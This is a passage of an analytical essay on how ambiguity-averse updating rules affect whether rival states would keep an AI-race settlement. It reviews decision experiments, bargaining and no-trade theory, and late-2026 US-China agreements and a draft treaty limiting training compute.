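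However, a sophisticated party does not always refuse to sign. In the equal-share example, a party that uses full Bayesian updating foresees no reversal and signs without enforcement. One that uses maximum likelihood updating foresees that it will race after good news, which reduces the value of signing from 0.5 to 0.47. It would give up as much as 0.03 to be bound. If nobody can bind it, it will still sign, because racing from the start is worth even less. It also has no reason of its own to warn its partner.

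## How do people update in experiments?

In most laboratory tests, ambiguity-averse people behave like the party in the three-outcome example. They ignore outcomes that can no longer happen, and so abandon their plans. It is less clear whether they foresee doing this. The updating rule they follow seems to depend on the kind of news they receive.

### Plans usually give way

*A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment close to the three-outcome example. The researchers showed 90 people a bucket of 30 table tennis balls, 10 yellow and 20 blue or green in an unknown proportion. Each person chose between betting on yellow and betting on blue, and between betting on yellow or green and betting on blue or green. They then answered both questions again, supposing they had learned that the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid €4. The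 researchers left out six people who reported no real preference in at least one choice.

Yellow stands for an existing method deciding the race, blue for a new method deciding it, and green for nobody building a decisive system. The bet on blue or green pays like the three-outcome settlement, and the bet on yellow or green pays like racing. In the other pair, the bet on yellow pays like the existing-method settlement, and the bet on blue pays like racing. The subjects faced more ambiguity than the party in the example, because the chance of blue could have been anything from 0 to 2/3.

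Forty-six of the remaining 84 people were ambiguity averse, meaning they chose the equivalent of the settlement in both pairs. The table shows what they did after the news.

| Choices after "not green" | People | Three-outcome settlement | Existing-method settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bet that wins on yellow, both times | 29 | broken | kept |
| The bet that wins on blue, both times | 6 | kept | broken |
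| The same bets as before | 6 | kept | kept |
| The opposite of both earlier bets | 5 | broken | broken |

So 34 of the 46 people would have broken the three-outcome settlement, and 11 would have broken the existing-method one. The 35 people in the first two rows were consequentialists who violated dynamic consistency. Only six people kept both plans.

Some of these reversals must be mistakes, because 11 of the 32 ambiguity-neutral people (34 percent) also reversed a plan, though in theory they had no reason to. But 87 percent of the ambiguity-averse people reversed one.

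The news in this experiment was imaginary, and each of the four bets concerned a separate draw, so nobody revisited an earlier plan. Bleichrodt and colleagues used real news. A volunteer drew the winning card from their bag of 200 at the start, without showing it. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. The volunteer then announced whether it was odd or even, and the subjects chose a colour again. A correct bet paid €10.

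| | Ambiguity averse (51 people) | Ambiguity neutral (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Violated dynamic consistency | 47% | 21% |
| Violated consequentialism | 26% | 21% |

The first column probably understates the problem. Nineteen ambiguity-averse people passed both tests, which in theory they should not be able to do. Eighteen of them did so by betting on red for both odd and even cards. That gave them 66 chances in 200, when a combination of blue and yellow would have given them 67, but red was never ambiguous, so they had no reason to change their bets after the news. If these people do not count as dynamically consistent, only 18 percent of the ambiguity-averse group were. The equivalent figure for Dominiak and colleagues is 13 percent.

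The people who chose the combination of blue and yellow provide a cleaner test, because the announcement removed half of their hedge either way. Of the 22 who were ambiguity averse, 17 switched to red and four kept their plan. Only two of the ambiguity-neutral people who had chosen the same hedge, about 10 percent, switched to red. Half of the rest swapped blue for yellow or the reverse, but they may just have been indifferent between the two.

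The evidence on consequentialism is a little weaker than the evidence on dynamic consistency. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested it by comparing each person's final choice with a choice from another bag, which a different volunteer had filled. Someone who trusted one volunteer more than the other could have failed the test without caring about what might have been.

### Do people foresee the change?

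Bleichrodt and colleagues did not tell their subjects that they would choose again, so the results cannot show who would have planned for it. In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Konstantinos Georgalos told 58 subjects in advance that they would receive new information. The subjects watched 20 red, blue and yellow balls tumble in a transparent machine, where it was almost impossible to count them. In each of 60 problems, they divided a budget of tokens among the three colours. They then learned that one colour had not been drawn, lost any tokens they had put on it, and could redistribute the rest.

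A resolute subject leaves the remaining tokens where they are. A naive subject begins with the same allocation but then moves tokens. A sophisticated subject begins with a different allocation, because they expect to move tokens later. Georgalos fitted a model of each type, and an expected utility model, to each person's 120 decisions.

A similar experiment had very different results. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (2023), Caferra, Hey and colleagues asked students in Bari to divide money between "left" and "right" twice in each of 35 problems. Squares that kept changing colour on a screen gave the students a rough idea of the chances. One group of 58 earned money from their choices, and another group of 58 did not.

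| Best-fitting type | Georgalos | Caferra and colleagues, paid | Caferra and colleagues, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| Sophisticated | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Naive or myopic | 16% | 5% | 9% |
| Resolute | 5% | 36% | 24% |

In both studies, expected utility was the most common type, but the results differed for the remaining participants. Of the 30 people whom Georgalos placed outside expected utility, 18 were sophisticated and three were resolute. Of the 25 people outside expected utility in the paid group in Bari, one was sophisticated and 21 were resolute. If signatories were like the paid group in Bari, most ambiguity-averse parties would keep a settlement they had planned to keep.

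The Bari result deserves less weight for two reasons. First, when Caferra and colleagues tried their method on simulated subjects, it labelled 38 percent of expected-utility maximisers and 30 percent of sophisticated subjects as resolute. Second, their published estimates imply very little ambiguity. The range of probabilities typically extends no more than 5 percent either side of the true figure, which for an even chance means 0.475 to 0.525. With a range that narrow, resolute, sophisticated and expected-utility subjects should all make nearly the same choices, and it is hard to see how the data could distinguish them.

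The type in the third row also differs between the two studies. Georgalos's naive subject plans for the whole problem and later changes their mind, as a naive signatory would. The myopic subject in the Bari study treats each stage as if it were the last, and so never makes a full plan. That study had no category for subjects who make a plan and then reverse it.

The small number of resolute people in Georgalos's results fits the simpler experiments, where six of 46 and four of 22 ambiguity-averse people kept to their plans. Those counts come from people's choices, without fitting a model. The balance between sophisticated and naive people is much less certain. At a looser standard of statistical significance, Georgalos classed 34 percent as sophisticated and 21 percent as naive. When he allowed for the possibility that people's attitude to risk changes after news, that explanation was the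 best fit for 17 percent of people, and the sophisticated share fell to 24 percent. Nearly half of the people whose choices did not fit expected utility were ambiguity seeking, so the results do not describe ambiguity-averse people alone.

### Which updating rule fits?

The urn experiments favour full Bayesian updating. Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (1999) set out to test it against maximum likelihood updating in *An Experimental Study of Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, a conference paper that became a journal article in 2000. They asked three of the four questions that Dominiak and colleagues later used, but did not pay participants for their answers.

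The two rules lead to different choices once someone learns the ball is not green. An ambiguity-averse person who uses full Bayesian updating prefers yellow, because there may be no blue balls at all. One who uses maximum likelihood updating prefers blue, because the news was most likely if no balls were green, which would make 20 of the 30 blue. Cohen and colleagues found that more people followed full Bayesian updating. Dominiak and colleagues found the same among their 35 ambiguity-averse consequentialists, of whom 29 chose yellow and six chose blue.

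However, these figures may exaggerate the support for full Bayesian updating. Dominiak and colleagues told subjects that if the ball drawn for one of these questions was green, the experimenters would keep drawing until they got one that wasn't. The final ball was therefore certain not to be green, whatever the mixture, so subjects learned nothing about how many balls were blue from being told "not green". A careful subject had no reason to drop any prior, even under maximum likelihood updating. Dominiak and colleagues cite an argument that full Bayesian updating suits news of this kind, while maximum likelihood updating suits news that is informative about the urn.

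People seem to drop estimates when news bears on which estimate is right. In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) had subjects take turns predicting the value of a good. The second person in each sequence made one prediction after seeing the first person's, and another after receiving a private signal. They gave the signal the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes if it agreed with their first prediction, and more than that if it disagreed.

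Maximum likelihood reasoning can produce this pattern. Suppose the second person is unsure whether the first was competent. A signal that contradicts the first person's prediction is more likely if that person was careless, so the second person assumes carelessness and largely ignores the prediction. If the signal agrees with the prediction, the second person assumes the first was competent and continues to rely on the prediction. De Filippis and colleagues found that their data conflicted with full Bayesian updating. They explain the data with a generalisation of maximum likelihood updating, which they then supported in a separate experiment.

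A larger experiment found a similar response to advice from AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. For each photograph, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, read an AI system's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the verdict. About half of the participants knew nothing about the system's accuracy, and the rest received details of its training and error rates.

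The verdict had the largest effect on people who had been nearly certain of the opposite, less on people who had been unsure, and almost none on people who had been nearly certain of the same answer. Bayes' rule implies a larger effect on people who were unsure than on those nearly certain of the opposite. A report that is right 80 percent of the time should move a belief of 0.5 to 0.8, but a belief of 0.05 only to about 0.17. The pattern was the same whether or not people were told how accurate the system was. Kovach and colleagues did not design the experiment to test rules for sets of priors, and two models that depart from Bayes' rule in other ways fitted the average responses better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did.

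Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found confirmation bias, whereas other studies found that people overreact to contradiction. Their subjects misread 19 percent of the signals that contradicted their beliefs, and acted as though they had missed 28 percent of all signals. One possible explanation for the difference is that people find it easier to abandon a belief they took from someone else, like the second person in a sequence of predictions, than one they formed themselves. That would not explain why the participants who judged photographs moved furthest when the AI system contradicted them, since they had formed their own opinions.

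The experiments suggest that people keep all their estimates when news only rules out an outcome, but drop some when it reveals which estimates were wrong. A party that kept every estimate after learning that a decisive system was coming would break the three-outcome settlement. If the same party dropped its pessimistic estimates after a surprisingly good benchmark result, it would also break the equal-share settlement, which would have survived under full Bayesian updating. The prediction about the equal-share settlement is less secure, because neither De Filippis and colleagues nor Kovach and colleagues asked anyone to choose between a guaranteed payment and a gamble.

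### Messages that may be false

The experimental evidence is more favorable to the unreliable-report settlement. In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment with a coin toss and a message that might be false, ambiguity-averse people typically did not dilate. Tang points out that this is inconsistent with both full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating. The two rules make the same prediction here because a message of "tails" has probability one half whatever the chance that messages are true.

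Tang's own rule, which predicts the result, also fits a finding by another economist, Liang, that people underreact to information of unknown accuracy. Suppose the report in the unreliable-report example is favourable and its accuracy is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Tang's rule uses the accuracy that makes a favourable report most likely, which is 0.7 if the settlement will pay and 0.5 if it won't. The report then raises the chance of payment from 0.55 to about 0.63. Someone who assumed an accuracy of 0.6 would raise it to about 0.65.

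The absence of dilation seems to conflict with the results of Bleichrodt and colleagues, in which 17 of 22 people gave up a hedge after news that made either half of it ambiguous. The results may differ because the ambiguity had different sources. The coin had known odds and only the message was doubtful, so people could keep the original odds by ignoring the message. In the hedging experiment, the card's colour was ambiguous from the start and the announcement was certainly true. The hedge really had lost half of its value as protection, and people could not restore that value by distrusting the news.

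If signatories behaved the same way, a settlement with known odds could survive rumours and doubtful intelligence, but one that worked by hedging between outcomes would remain vulnerable to reliable news. An outsider would also find it harder to destroy an agreement by planting an ambiguous report, though a credible one could still succeed.

These experiments provide less evidence about whether people would pay to avoid news, because in the studies of plans by Dominiak, Bleichrodt, Georgalos and Caferra and their colleagues, the news was part of the task and subjects could not refuse it.

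### From urns to governments

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' experiment, choosing red instead of the hedge reduced the expected payment by five cents. The researchers argue that subjects who did not care would have chosen at random, and that the choices were not random. They also warn that raising the price of avoiding ambiguity would make some ambiguity-averse people look neutral or even ambiguity seeking. Larger stakes could therefore change the results in either direction, by making people think harder or by making caution more expensive.

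The subjects were also individuals, mostly students, and in the experiments on plans they received only one piece of news in each problem before their final choice. An AI race would produce a stream of benchmark results, product releases and intelligence reports. *Learning under ambiguity* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) came closer to those conditions. In its experiment, 64 finance students traded options on unnamed companies newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and received more information about the shares' past performance as the experiment went on.

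With more information, the students became more sensitive to differences between likely and unlikely price movements, but they remained just as pessimistic. If their behaviour reflects a set of priors, the set shrank as evidence accumulated. They moved towards expected utility but were still some way from it. This suggests that the ambiguity a party faces might decline gradually as it learned about a rival, which would weaken one of its reasons to settle. A single success would probably not remove its caution.

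People in urn experiments also know how many balls the urn contains, which colours are possible, and exactly what an announcement would rule out. A government would have no comparable knowledge about an AI race. It might not have a definite range of estimates, and then it could not tell whether it was keeping every prior or only some. Its analysts might rebuild their estimates after each report, as in Yan's example, and none of these experiments tested that.

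Governments may also take advice from AI systems, which could be more averse to ambiguity than people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered several small open-weight language models a choice between a gamble with even odds and one with unknown odds. Most of them chose the known odds nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. The models received no news between choices, so the result is evidence about whether such an adviser would recommend signing a settlement, but not about whether it would recommend keeping one.

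Perhaps the most important difference is that nobody else relied on the subjects' plans. A student who switched from blue to red broke no promise and harmed no partner, whereas a signatory that changed its plan would have to expect retaliation and a loss of trust. Those consequences could easily outweigh the advantage of 1/63 that racing has in the three-outcome example, but they might not outweigh the advantage of 1/3 that it would have if the signatory faced as much ambiguity as Dominiak and colleagues' subjects did.

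## Could the two sides agree on a new split after the news?

The subjects in these experiments had nobody to bargain with, but a signatory that wants to leave a settlement has a partner that might offer it a larger share to stay. Whether such an offer can succeed depends on the least each side would accept instead of racing, which for ambiguity-averse parties depends on how they update on the news.

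### The least each side will accept

Suppose that in the equal-share example the winner of a race gets 1 and the loser gets nothing, so the shares in a settlement also add up to 1. Both sides hold the same set of priors and see the good news, G, which favours the first side. After G, the first side's chance of winning is 0.4 under p1 and 0.8 under p2, so the second side's chance is 0.6 under p1 and 0.2 under p2.

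Under full Bayesian updating, each side values racing at its own worst case. The first side accepts any share of at least 0.4, and the second accepts at least 0.2. A settlement can therefore give the first side anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The equal split is within this range, so the sides do not need to renegotiate.

Under maximum likelihood updating, both sides keep only p2. The first side now demands 0.8 and the second still accepts 0.2, so that is the only possible split. The first side would abandon an equal split, but a new deal on these terms could still prevent a race. Only the first side's updating rule affects this result, because the second side's worst case is p2 and it accepts 0.2 under either rule.

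Full Bayesian parties have room to bargain because they judge the same race by different priors. The first side fears p1 and the second fears p2. If racing costs each side c, the width of the range is

(first side's highest chance of winning − its lowest) + 2c

With a cost of 0.1, the first side's share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 under full Bayesian updating, but only from 0.7 to 0.9 under maximum likelihood updating. A leader who updates by maximum likelihood would accept an equal split only if the cost were at least 0.3.

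A new split of 0.8 and 0.2 avoids a race but takes away the second side's insurance. If the second side foresees the change and expects to keep half after any other news, it values signing at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32 in the worst case, instead of 0.5. The first side might also ask for more later if its lead kept growing, which is the commitment problem again.

### When both sides have good news

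Suppose instead that each side receives a favourable confidential report on its own prospects. Each report works as G did for the first side. Under p1, a side has a 0.3 probability of receiving a favourable report and, if it does, a 0.4 probability of winning. Under p2, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. Because the sides are now alike, assume that every prior gives each an even chance of winning before the reports arrive.

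The table compares the two rules with a single prior halfway between p1 and p2.

| News | Beliefs | Least each side accepts (first, second) | First side's possible shares | With a racing cost of 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, favours first side | Full Bayesian | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| Public, favours first side | Single prior | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 only | 0.57 to 0.77 |
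| Public, favours first side | Maximum likelihood | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80 only | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Private, both favourable | Full Bayesian | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Private, both favourable | Single prior | 0.67, 0.67 | none | none |
| Private, both favourable | Maximum likelihood | 0.80, 0.80 | none | none |

Fearon found in his work on war that private information can prevent a bargain even between parties with a single prior. Maximum likelihood updating widens the gap between their demands. Parties that use full Bayesian updating can still agree, because each one's caution offsets the effect of its good news.

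Single-prior parties can still agree. If the second side insists on 0.67, the first can infer that the second also received a favourable report. The two reports cancel out, so both sides should lower their estimates to 0.5 and accept the equal split.

Maximum likelihood parties cannot make this inference. A side whose report is unfavourable keeps p1, the prior that made such a report most likely. Under p1 the reports are slightly misleading, so a side with an unfavourable one wins with probability (0.5 − 0.12)/0.7, or about 0.54, and it too would rather race than take half. Since each side prefers to race whatever report it receives, neither learns anything from the other's willingness to race. With a racing cost of 0.02, both sides would have planned, before seeing their reports, to honour the settlement, worth 0.5, but would end up in a race they had valued at 0.48. They could avoid this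 by showing each other their reports. If both reports are favourable, every prior gives each side an even chance of winning.

Other evidence suggests that ambiguity aversion can make bargaining easier when each side has private information. *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment* (Bose and Mutuswami, 2012) starts from a model by Myerson and Satterthwaite, in which private information prevents a buyer and a seller from always trading when they should. It adds a little ambiguity about each side's private information and assumes that both sides judge by the worst case. Trading rules can then be designed that are almost efficient. Rival governments would still need to agree on such rules and trust whoever ran them.

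### Durable agreements

Sometimes everyone wants to change a settlement, not just the leader. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) gives an example of an arrangement that is efficient among those that give people an incentive to reveal what they know, but that the parties may still unanimously reject. The paper also shows that some efficient arrangements are *durable*, meaning that the parties would never all agree to replace them after learning their private information.

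The equal split is durable between full Bayesian parties, who each value a race at 0.4 or less, but not between maximum likelihood parties with private reports, who would both vote to race.

One side can still leave a durable settlement. After public good news, the two sides would never both agree to scrap the equal split, since the second side values racing at only 0.2. If the settlement bound them, they would not both agree to different shares either, because any change would make one of them worse off. But a maximum likelihood leader can start a race without its partner's consent. An arrangement can also fail to be durable without endangering peace, if all the parties prefer to replace it with another peaceful one.

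Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, reconsidered the problem by asking how the limits of contracting depend on when the parties commit. Parties might do better if they can agree before any of them has private information. AI developers are unlikely to have that opportunity, because they already have private information about their own systems when negotiations begin.

### Why private news should not lead to trade

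The best-known result on this subject is the *no-trade theorem* for markets, from *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982). It concerns traders who have already shared their risks as well as possible and then receive private information. The theorem applies if none of them likes risk, they agree on how to interpret the information, and their willingness to trade is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, the traders can agree only to a trade that leaves all of them indifferent, even though their estimates now differ.

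The reason is that the only remaining motive for trade is to win a bet, and the other side's acceptance is evidence that the bet is a bad one. In Milgrom and Stokey's example, two people consider a $1 bet on which of two outcomes will occur. There are five possible signals, and the third has occurred. One person can't tell it from the fourth, and the other can't tell it from the second. Each therefore sees a 2/3 chance of winning, and if they reason no further, they bet.

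If they do reason further, the bet unravels:

1. The second person can recognise the first signal, which strongly favours the first person, and would refuse the bet.
2. The first person can't tell the first signal from the second. If the bet is on, the signal must be the second, which favours the second person. The first person would therefore refuse after either.
3. The same argument from the other end shows that the second person would refuse after the fourth or fifth signal.
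4. The bet can therefore take effect only after the third signal, when the odds are even. Anyone slightly averse to risk declines it.

The theorem applies only partly to a treaty. It suggests that rivals who each have a single prior and agree on what a benchmark result means would not both want to replace an efficient settlement with a race. But rival governments may well disagree about that meaning. More importantly, the theorem covers only changes that need everyone's consent. The leader can start racing without the other side's consent, so there is no acceptance for it to treat as a warning.

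### No trade with a set of priors

If the parties judge by their worst case, the updating rule determines whether the theorem still holds. *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) considers parties that start from fixed payoffs, share a set of priors and receive private news. Under full Bayesian updating, there is no bet that every party would accept whatever it had learned, but such a bet can exist under maximum likelihood updating.

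Their example has four states, whose probabilities are

(1 + t)/5, 2t/5, (2 − 2t)/5, (2 − t)/5

where t is somewhere between 0 and 1. The first party learns whether the state is one of the first two. The second learns whether the state's number is odd or even. Consider the event that the state is either the first or the fourth. After either piece of news, a maximum likelihood updater in the first position gives this event a probability of 1/2, and one in the second position gives it 1/3. The first would happily buy a ticket that pays $1 in this event for 40 cents, and the second would happily sell it. Both know this in advance, even though they started with identical beliefs. The two maximum likelihood developers who race whatever their reports are in the same position.

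Kajii and Ui (2007), in *Interim Efficient Allocations under Uncertainty*, extended the favourable result to payoffs that vary with the news. If an arrangement is efficient before the news, and each party's own news makes its payoff certain, parties who use full Bayesian updating will never all want to replace it. This result is a multi-party counterpart to the proof that full Bayesian updating protects a guaranteed share, and it does not require rectangular beliefs.

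A settlement with uncertain payments has no such protection. In another of their examples, two parties divide a total of 4. The first party's claim pays 3 with a known probability of 2/3 and otherwise pays 1, so it is worth about 2.33. The second party receives the rest, worth about 1.67. The first party then receives private news. Whatever the news is, the chance of the high payment could now be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. The first party goes by the lowest chance, so it values its claim at only 2. It would now exchange the claim for a sure 2.2, which it would have refused before the news, and the second party would accept the remaining 1.8. An exchange of this kind would not harm a treaty, because it replaces an uncertain payment with a fixed one. But the example shows that parties who initially agree on the odds can still unanimously abandon an efficient deal.

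Extending the no-trade theorem to every efficient arrangement requires the parties to have more restricted beliefs. In the doctoral dissertation *Linking Behavioral Economics, Axiomatic Decision Theory and General Equilibrium Theory*, Wakai (2002) proved that the theorem holds for worst-case parties if their sets of priors are rectangular for the news they might receive. The parties may receive different private news and need not know which news will arrive, but each must have anticipated the kind of news that does. These conditions are severe for an AI settlement because a leak might bring news that nobody anticipated, and rectangular beliefs can stop a party from signing at all, as in the three-outcome example.

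Resolute choice does not solve the problem either. Halevy found that two trading parties who each remain faithful to their own plans may still agree to replace an efficient contract after receiving different information. The information can change each party's view of which contracts are possible. Halevy also identified a further condition on preferences that rules out such replacements. Galanis (2019), in *Speculative Trade and the Value of Public Information*, showed that neither the absence of speculative trade nor the Hirshleifer effect depends on expected utility. So ambiguity aversion alone does not make an agreement unstable.

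### How updating can spoil a market

The choice of rule can also harm parties that trade through a market instead of negotiating. Beissner and Zierhut built an economy with two traders who have the same tastes and the same set of priors. Their incomes differ, but the total available at each date does not depend on which events occur. Two assets let them insure each other completely. At first, each plans to consume half of the total at every date, which is efficient.

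News then arrives that leaves one of two events possible and rules out others. Under full Bayesian updating, the traders keep to their plans. Under maximum likelihood updating, both raise the probability of one final outcome from 1/2 to 2/3. The price of the asset that pays in that outcome rises from 2 to 8/3, and the price of the other asset falls from 2 to 4/3. The trader who had promised to deliver the first asset loses heavily and consumes a quarter of the total, while the other consumes three quarters. If the news had gone the other way, their positions would have been reversed. Some other allocation would have been better for both traders under every prior.

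These traders follow Bewley's model, so the example does not directly describe parties that use the worst-case rule. The traders also take prices as given and cannot default on past trades, whereas two governments would bargain over terms and either could walk away. The result would be more relevant if a settlement paid its members in tradable claims on AI companies' profits. Ordinary trading could then undo an equal division without either government breaking a promise.

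## Which terms would make an AI agreement more durable?

Negotiators can choose the terms of an agreement more easily than they can change how the parties revise their beliefs. As of early December 2026, nobody has signed an AI settlement, but governments and companies have made narrower agreements that suggest where negotiations would start.

### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side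 would have to tell the other.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Afterwards, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also wanted American labs to keep their lead, and that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions the same week. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi calls for closer communication about AI risks and for AI to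 stay under human control. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The White House Accord is an agreement between the US government and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists its deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

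None of these agreements shares the gains from AI or requires anyone to stop racing. But a government could learn something about its rival's capabilities from either the incident alerts or the shared tests.

### A draft treaty to halt the race

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much more demanding agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would stop its members from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

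The draft's main limits are on the number of computing operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which may use only methods on an approved list. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may run a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, which the draft rates at 990 trillion operations a second per chip, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the banned one.

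Members would check compliance by locating existing chips, tracking new ones and giving inspectors continuing physical access to large clusters. They would also restrict research on better training methods, and use interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. The United States and China would form the initial governing council. Each would have a veto over the treaty's technical body and keep its own means of checking on the other.

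The draft has no fixed end date. It would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and one possible test is several years of success in solving alignment problems. The draft reserves supervised AI work and the chips for it to members, so a state that left early would lose both. States outside the treaty would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and members could go further to disrupt a project approaching superintelligence.

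Members of this treaty would keep the use of present-day AI and gain protection from a rival's superintelligence. They would not divide a prize, so the treaty is not an AI settlement in the sense used here. It would depend on a shared belief that winning the race is dangerous even for the winner. In the equal-share example, suppose that a race ends in a disaster worth 0 to everyone with probability d. After good news, a party that uses maximum likelihood updating values racing at 0.8(1 − d), so it stays if d is above 3/8. If it values a disaster at −2, much worse than losing, it stays if d is above about 11 percent. In both cases, a party that judges by its worst case uses its highest estimate of d.

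The same reasoning suggests that the agreement would weaken if evidence emerged that superintelligence had become safe, because the leader would again have a reason to race. The parties would therefore do well to agree on how to divide the gains before that happened. Scher and colleagues think their limits would work if governments adopted them now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and that many of their numbers are guesses.

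### Fixed shares and shares that follow performance

No one has tried the terms below in an AI agreement. Recommendations without an attribution are inferences from the theory.

A guaranteed share suits a party that uses full Bayesian updating, because the party will then leave only if it had planned to. Payments that depend on performance, or on which methods succeed, don't ensure this. Some settlements with such payments would still survive, as the existing-method settlement did, but a negotiator would need to know the party's updating rule and its range of estimates to identify them.

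A guaranteed half share does not hold a party that uses maximum likelihood updating, which valued racing at 0.8 after good news. One remedy is to make sure that half is worth a lot. If value grows with the logarithm of wealth, as in Drexler's argument, and a race would leave the winner with 90 percent of the world's resources and the loser with 10 percent, then on a scale from 0 for losing to 1 for winning, an equal half is worth

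ln(0.5/0.1) / ln(0.9/0.1) = 0.73

This would keep a party with a threshold of 0.8, which valued racing at 0.70, in the agreement, but not one that uses maximum likelihood updating. If the winner would take 99 percent, half is worth 0.85 and both would stay. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would value half less.

A guaranteed share doesn't reward good work. That may be an advantage in an agreement meant to slow a race, but it could leave less to share if the gains depend on continued research. The partner guaranteeing the share also has to be able to pay it, whoever turns out to be ahead.

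### Signing before the comparison

The parties should sign and be bound by the agreement before they compare capabilities, because a party that knows it is ahead no longer has a reason to insure itself. This holds whatever rule they use to update their beliefs.

Rivals can no longer sign an agreement with no idea who is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But rivals can still sign before the next important comparison, such as a joint evaluation or a new generation of models.

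Scher and colleagues recommend building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They argue that arms control has usually developed this way, and that governments can start before they are ready for the full agreement. The US–China dialogue could be the first stage. But if transparency comes first, the two sides may learn who is ahead before either has promised anything. A first stage in which they shared methods for testing safety, but not the results of capability tests, would carry less of this risk.

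Early binding also takes away a party's chance to respond to what it learns, including some things that both sides would want it to respond to.

### What inspectors should report

Monitoring reassures each party that its partner is complying, but it can also reveal who is ahead. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, identify a related trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They find evidence of this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

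They worry that a rival could exploit what it learns about a state's defences. In an AI settlement, the same information could do harm even if no one planned an attack, because a party that discovered its partner's weakness would think better of its own chances of winning a race. Both problems are reasons to prefer inspections that show whether the parties are complying but not who is ahead.

In Yan's example, the party puts its chance of being ahead between 0.3 and 0.7, and honouring the settlement is worth 0.3. Suppose inspectors are 95 percent likely to report that both sides are complying, whoever is ahead. The report then has the same probability under every prior, so the main updating rules all leave the range unchanged, and the party keeps honouring the settlement.

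If the inspectors instead publish a count of each side's chips, the count might favour the party with probability 0.8 if it is ahead and 0.2 if it is behind. After a favourable count, a party that uses maximum likelihood updating raises its estimate of the chance that it is ahead to 0.90. It then values racing at 0.81 and leaves the agreement. A party that uses full Bayesian updating would stay.

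The draft treaty's limits partly suit this kind of reporting, because a cluster is either within them or not. Scher and colleagues also want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would reduce the need for intrusive inspections. But their plan depends on finding nearly all the chips, and a full inventory would show how much computing power each side has. The parties could let only the technical body see the inventory. That would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which relies on the United States and China each checking independently because neither trusts the other.

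Concealing rank also does not make the three-outcome settlement more durable, because the party there left after learning that a decisive system was coming, without learning whose it would be. A message through the US–China incident channel might convey the same information.

### Reports of known accuracy

In the unreliable-report example, the party left after either report because it thought the source might be right anywhere from 30 to 70 percent of the time. Suppose the parties first tested their inspectors on sites where they already knew the truth, and found them right between 65 and 75 percent of the time.

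| Report | Chance the settlement will pay | Full Bayesian | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.69 to 0.79 | stays | stays |
| Unfavourable | 0.29 to 0.40 | leaves | leaves |

The party would have planned both responses in advance, so its partner could predict them. The test stops a party that uses full Bayesian updating from leaving after good news. It has the opposite effect on a party that uses maximum likelihood updating. With the wide range, that party took even an unfavourable report as a reason for confidence, but with the test it treats the report as a warning.

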